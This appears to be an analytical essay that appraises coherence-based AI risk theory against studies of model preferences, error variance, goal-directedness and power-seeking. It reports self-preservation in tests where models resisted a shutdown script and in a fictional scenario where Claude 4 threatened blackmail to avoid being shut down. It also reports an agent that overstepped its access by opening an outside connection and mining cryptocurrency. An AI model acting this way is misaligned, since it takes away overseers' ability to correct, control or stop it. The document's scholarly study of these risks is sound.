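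A model can have consistent preferences without working any harder for what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised each model that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked near either the top or the bottom. A panel of other models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

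| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, since urging them to try hard improved it. They also did not ignore the promises altogether, because their work got worse when the cause was harmful. They may have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that would not explain this decline. The fitted utilities predicted further choices between outcomes very well but barely predicted the quality of the work.

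### Bias and variance in errors

A different use of the word "coherence" comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether an AI that fails is likely to pursue the wrong goal consistently or to behave erratically. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. Suppose a program should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, the squared error is 9, all of it is bias, and error-incoherence is 0. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but the average choice is correct, so all of the error is variance and error-incoherence is 1.

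Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors varied more.

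As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. The larger model is more accurate and varies less, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small model.

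Hägele and colleagues' measure is also independent of the preference axioms. The agent with cyclic preferences who makes the same three trades and loses $3 every time shows no variance. A program that is indifferent between 17 and 23 degrees can toss a coin without violating any axiom, but its error-incoherence is 1. The measure requires a correct answer from outside the agent, whereas the axioms only compare an agent's preferences with one another.

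Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with clear correct answers, where they think training rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't average irreversible actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

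### Conduct over long tasks

Language-model agents, which use tools and take many actions in a row, still often fail to finish long jobs. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to collect a set number of valid items. The agents completed many of the tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the target was 100. On the 77 long computing tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48.1%, and 16.8% of attempts across all the models succeeded.

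Such failures can occur even when an agent's goal stays the same. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, an agent will complete about 90% of ten-step jobs but only about 37% of hundred-step jobs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore proposes predicting success on a long task from performance on its parts and studying only the difference between predicted and actual success. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which would lower the success rate without any change in the agent's goal.

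*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal, a measure that is meant to separate willingness from ability. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately by taking several readings, but takes only one when asked to build the tallest possible tower. Its low tower then reflects a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of skill. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed by this standard.

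*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that kept to its goal when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder. The agent also coped with goals that required an intermediate step, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. In both studies the researchers set the goal, so the results do not show whether the models have lasting goals of their own.

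### Where the measurements agree and clash

The table groups the main results by what the researchers observed.

| Evidence | Study | Main result | Change with capability or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Mazeika and colleagues | Under 1% cycles in the largest models | More coherent |
| Stated preference | Chawla and colleagues | One ranking sufficed in 8 of 28 combinations | No clear pattern |
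| Choice, then doing the task | Wang and colleagues | Marked preferences, many shared by all models | Fewer cycles, partly owing to less position bias |
| Work for a promised outcome | Zhou and Ackerman | Preferred outcomes did not improve the work | Not a focus of the study |
| Errors in reasoning and action | Hägele and colleagues | Longer attempts had more erratic errors | Mixed; depends on difficulty |
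| Long computing tasks | *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | Best model completed 48.1% | Measures success, not coherence |

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. agree that more capable models choose more consistently between pairs of options. The apparent conflict with Hägele et al. is mostly a difference in wording, since a model can have fewer cycles in its preferences while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining errors.

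A more serious disagreement is over whether fitted utilities guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues infer from the open questions that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. But asking a model which painting it would save is close to asking for its preference again. Zhou and Ackerman's test is more demanding because the model had to do something else well to get the outcome it preferred. In that test, the fitted utilities made no detectable difference.

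Testing the same models in all three ways would help settle this. A researcher could fit utilities to an agent's stated choices, then give it a long task in which it could quietly bring about an outcome it ranks highly. The researcher could then check whether the agent does so more often than chance, even when this makes it do the task less well.

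## The economists' tests applied to coherence-based AI theory

Lakatos's test for novel facts fits coherence-based AI theory better than it fits much of economics, because the theory's proponents published their main forecasts years before there were systems to check them against. No philosopher or economist seems to have published a full Lakatosian appraisal of the theory, but two discussions come close.

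### Criticism from AI researchers

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act reliably on human values, have traditionally assumed that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and so have looked for ways to align a maximizer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a rational agent need not have complete preferences and that many utility functions take too much computation to maximize. Like Shah, they find expected utility theory "only weakly informative" about what AI will do unless a forecaster adds assumptions about the AI's preferences.

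Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list alternatives, so an appraiser can compare coherence-based theory with its rivals. Most of the economists' case histories lacked rivals. Mechanistic analyses cover what behaviour a particular way of training or programming AI is likely to produce. Economic and evolutionary analyses cover which systems will be competitive or will spread. Resource-rational analyses cover what a system can do with limited computing power.

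In an online dialogue in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was deeper evidence for the theory than anything in economics, because brains that had evolved for life on the savanna took people to the moon. Ngo asked for successful predictions instead. Yudkowsky replied that the theory seldom gets credit for its predictions, because people have usually already made them by common sense. For example, it predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops him from making it. Ngo found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can check yet without helping to explain things people can check.

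Ngo asked for what Blaug had asked of economists. The moon landings are use-novel, since nobody used them to build expected utility theory, but they are weak evidence for it because a theory that people are good at learning and planning explains them equally well. People reached the moon even though many make Allais's choices, so the example shows how much an agent can achieve without full coherence.

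A commenter on the dialogue offered a better prediction, about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, but doing both at once wastes energy, so the theory predicts that the cell will suppress one of the two reactions. More generally, biologists should be able to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If they find an exception, they should also find that the reaction has a use they had overlooked. The commenter agreed that finding no such use would count heavily against the theory, whereas Lakatos's imaginary astronomer never named a result that would count against Newton.

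### A provisional core

Nobody seems to have set out the theory's core in Lakatos's terms, so the list below is a new reconstruction. The verdicts after it are also new unless attributed to a named critic.

- **Hard core:** A sufficiently capable AI system has preferences about outcomes in the world. It will not keep wasting what it values in ways that people could notice. People can therefore forecast its behaviour by treating it as an expected-utility maximizer.
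- **Protective belt:** Assumptions about what the system wants and believes, what it is able to do, how training shaped its goals, how its developers have restrained it, and how much capability is "sufficient".
- **Positive heuristic:** Take a proposed design, suppose that the system maximizes expected utility, and look for harmful plans that would score highly. Then ask which of these plans would help with almost any goal.
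- **Negative heuristic:** If a system behaves incoherently, blame its limited capability or a mistaken description of its goals.

Omohundro would probably accept most of this list. Yudkowsky might not, because in the dialogue he compared expected utility with addition and probability, which a failed forecast could not overturn. The comparison is fair for the theorems, but whether training produces systems that satisfy their conditions is an empirical question. Grace claims only that there is some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength. A core that contained only this claim would rule out very little, which is also the defect of Blaug's "weak versions" of the economists' assumptions.

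Proponents would therefore draw the boundary in different places, as economists did. This matters less here than it did for general equilibrium theory, because proponents made all three predictions below, and an appraiser can check them whichever list she prefers.

### Resistance to shutdown

In the abstract of his paper on AI drives, which he posted in November 2007, Omohundro forecast that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will try to prevent harm to themselves. He called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues turned the forecast into an engineering problem. They wanted to design "corrigible" agents, which let their programmers alter them or turn them off, don't deceive them, and repair safety measures that break. Proponents still expect this to be difficult. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces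 material from the online resources for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, headed with the claim that "intelligent" usually implies "incorrigible".

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic test, in which thirteen leading models solved a series of maths problems and typed a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

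The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they said that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it, and that it would be wiped. A model that was protecting itself should have resisted at least as much after learning this. The models' compliance fits better with the idea that they had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which one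 the user cared about more.

Thorstad finds the original resistance unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also notes that nothing harmful depended on the models' compliance, and that most of the trouble came from Grok 4. His caution is reasonable, though the frequent resistance of the three most capable models counts in the theory's favour. Nobody had observed such resistance in 2007, so the forecast was novel in the temporal sense. But a rival theory, that training makes models persist with assigned tasks, predicts the same resistance and better explains why clearer instructions removed it.

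Resistance to shutdown also follows from assumptions weaker than full coherence. Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent which prefers carrying on to being shut down will interfere with its off switch. His assumptions include transitivity and a weakened form of independence, but not completeness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the switch. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by blocking the switch or raise it to 90% by pressing the switch itself. If the agent prefers a higher chance of the better result, it will block the switch to get a 90% chance of carrying on, whatever utilities we assign to the two results.

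Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the switch. Thorstad compares the AI with his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when asked. An AI might similarly prefer to carry on unless someone asks it to stop. Its preferences can be coherent if carrying on after such a request counts as a different outcome from carrying on without one. A coherent AI could therefore resist or obey, much as demand can rise or fall under the Slutsky equation when a price goes up.

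### Acquisition of resources

Omohundro also forecast drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

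More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The axioms allow an AI to have such values too. An argument for the third claim therefore has to show that the AI would care very little about the harm it did.

Turner and colleagues asked instead what most possible goals have in common. In the earlier example, the robot did best by staying on for three-quarters of randomly drawn utility functions. Thorstad suggests replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three outside it, the robot's best state lies in Dreamland for 80% of such functions.

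A defender of the counting argument could accept that most robots would choose Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. She could instead reply that an intelligent robot would see that the twelve states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we cannot infer what the robot wants from the number of states, so the original three-quarters figure is unsupported as well. This is a good objection to counting utility functions, but it does not affect the narrower prediction that an agent with a particular goal will seek resources that help with that goal.

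Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited use in prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

One of the clearest apparent cases of an AI agent acquiring resources happened by accident. At the end of 2025, a team at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent it was training by reinforcement learning, had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors available to it to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. Omohundro's forecast depends on resources being useful for the agent's goals, but the mining diverted processors from the agent's training, and nobody showed that the agent had a use for the proceeds. A rival, mechanistic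 theory explains the incident without assuming any lasting goal. It holds that an agent trained to use a computer tries out things that people do with computers.

### Coherence rising with capability

Omohundro predicted in 2007 that self-improving systems would "strive for their actions to approximate rational economic behavior". Yudkowsky made a more specific prediction in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo. He expected that a large neural network trained until it solved lots of novel problems would tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible paths to them. It would then usually do something close to multiplying these weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Today's leading models solve many problems that did not appear in their training, so researchers can now test this forecast.

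Mazeika and colleagues' 2025 results agree with part of Yudkowsky's forecast. More capable models had fewer preference cycles and ranked lotteries more closely in line with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky made the forecast before anyone had these data, and the trend could have gone the other way. This is the theory's best novel success. But the forecast was about how an AI divides its resources, and these results come mostly from stated preferences. In Zhou and Ackerman's test, models' stated preferences barely affected the quality of their work.

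Greater general competence would also lead to fewer cycles, because a model that understands questions better and knows more facts will give fewer erratic answers on every subject, including its preferences. The lottery results are harder to explain this way, since a careful imitator of people should reproduce the Allais choices. But mathematical training could account for them, and Ge and colleagues found that it explained much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. Mathematical training also explains why the models were further from maximizing expected payoff when they had to work out the probabilities from past results. Coherence-based theory gives no particular reason to expect that difference.

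Omohundro's idea that AI systems would make themselves coherent is also untested, because the models in Mazeika and colleagues' study had not redesigned themselves. A proponent can reply that ordinary training also makes AI systems coherent. By Lakatos's standards, this revision is acceptable if the proponent also predicts which kinds of training will increase coherence and which will not, but ad hoc₁ otherwise.

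The table sets out the rival explanation for each prediction and a result that would favour coherence-based theory over it.

| Prediction | Is full coherence needed to derive it? | Rival explanation | Result that would favour coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | No, a preference for carrying on and a few weaker axioms are enough | The model persists with its task because its instructions conflict | Resistance rises with the value of the unfinished work, as the model's earlier choices imply |
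| Acquisition of resources | No, one goal that the resources help with is enough | The agent copies people or repeats what training rewarded | The agent takes the resources its goals require and ignores others that are just as easy to get |
| Coherence rising with capability | Coherence is itself the prediction | Models become more accurate and better at mathematics | Coherence also rises for new kinds of choice that have no correct answer |

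Suppose a model's earlier choices imply that it values obeying a request to stop as much as solving five problems. It should then stop when three problems remain and carry on when eight remain. This prediction can fail only if researchers estimate the model's values before seeing whether it stops, because values estimated afterwards can be made to fit either result.

On the evidence so far, the theory has made theoretical progress, because it led to testable forecasts that nobody else was making in 2007. Its empirical progress is modest. One of the three forecasts has partly come true in a way that supports the theory. For the other two, a rival explains the observations at least as well.

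### The reply from future capability

Defenders of the theory often reply that it concerns systems much more capable than today's, so they are not surprised that current models do not behave as it describes. Omohundro wrote of "sufficiently advanced" systems from the start, so nobody added this condition later to explain away a failure. Such limits are common in science and engineering. A bridge that stays steady on a calm day does not refute an engineer's prediction that it will sway in winds above 60 kilometres an hour.

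But the engineer named a wind speed, which anyone can measure without looking at the bridge. A proponent of coherence-based theory would similarly have to specify how capable an AI must be, by some measure other than its coherence. Some defenders say that any system able to reshape the world on its own as humans can must closely resemble a coherent agent. This is a real prediction if we can recognize such a system by what it achieves, but not if they would refuse to call a system generally intelligent because it was incoherent. Yudkowsky's condition in the dialogue, that the AI solves lots of novel problems, was independent of coherence. Since leading models now meet it, he can't use the reply to protect that forecast.

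The condition must also apply equally to evidence for and against the theory. If Claude's blackmail counts as early evidence for the theory, then the compliance of other models after clearer instructions counts as early evidence against it. A defender who accepts the first but dismisses the second as the behaviour of an immature system is protecting the theory's core from counterevidence.

How long she can reasonably wait depends on what she expected. Suppose she is 80% confident in the theory and thinks that, if it is true, each new generation of models has a 30% chance of being the first to resist shutdown clearly. Suppose also that no generation will do so if it is false. If five generations pass without clear resistance, her confidence should fall to

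0.8 × 0.7⁵ / (0.8 × 0.7⁵ + 0.2) ≈ 40%.

If she had thought the chance was 2% per generation, her confidence would fall only to about 78%. But then she could not also warn that the next generation was likely to resist. A proponent who states such a probability in advance supplies the time limit that Lakatos's method lacks.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky's early writing emphasized this route to powerful AI, but developers then made rapid progress by other means, largely by using more computing power. He admitted that failing to foresee this was a mistake, but maintained that his argument still held for a sufficiently capable AI. Ngo replied that a forecast also depends on nothing else making the argument less relevant, and is wrong if something does. Both points are sound.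 A claim about what coherent superintelligent agents would do may be true but will not help anyone who has to plan for the systems developers actually build.

Omohundro's other condition, that the drives will appear unless someone counteracts them, is easier to test. If a model accepts shutdown, a defender of the theory can say that its developers trained it to. The developers can check this by giving the same test to a version from before that training. If the earlier version is just as capable and also accepts shutdown, that explanation fails.

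### How AI differs from an economy

AI researchers can control their tests more tightly than economists, who can't rerun a recession with one consumer's tastes changed. They can erase a model's memory of a test, change one sentence and repeat the test a thousand times, or retrain an open-weight model to see what difference the training makes. Schlatter and colleagues' test relied on the auxiliary assumption that the models understood what the user wanted, and the DeepMind researchers could test that assumption directly. By Hausman's weak-link principle, proponents of coherence-based theory therefore have less excuse than economists for blaming a failed prediction on something other than the theory. Some auxiliary assumptions are still uncertain, because a model may recognize that it is in a test, and outsiders seldom know exactly how a company trained its models.

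Training also selects against mistakes more thoroughly than most markets, where many mistakes go unpunished, because training can penalize an error every time it lowers the score. Coherence may therefore be a better approximation for AI systems than it was for shoppers. But training also rewards any other behavior that raises the score, including stopping when asked.

It can also produce a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model would make such a crude mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what it would do.

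Economists' theories can change the people they describe, as when students learn expected utility theory and start to follow it. Developers have much more control over AI than economists have over people. Companies want agents that pursue a goal through long tasks, and if they succeed, their products will fit coherence-based theory better, partly because of how they were designed. Language models also learn from text that includes stories and arguments about AI resisting shutdown, so a model that resists may be acting out the theory's prediction. Developers could also choose a different design, such as the AI tools Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, whose preferences are coherent within a single task but don't extend beyond it.

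Blaug wanted economic theories to predict, but a theory of danger can be useful even if its predictions are rough. Suppose that a precaution costs a developer $1 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the theory is right. The precaution is worth taking if the theory has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being right, and the arguments for coherence may well justify that much belief. If the precaution instead means giving up a product worth $5 billion, the chance must be above one in two, and the theory's record so far does not support that much confidence.

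Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, which he calls a high safety tax. It therefore matters how likely a system is to resist shutdown, and in what circumstances. A developer unconvinced by the case for coherence still needs some precautions, because the key-collecting agent and the cryptocurrency-mining agent could both do damage whether or not they had coherent preferences.
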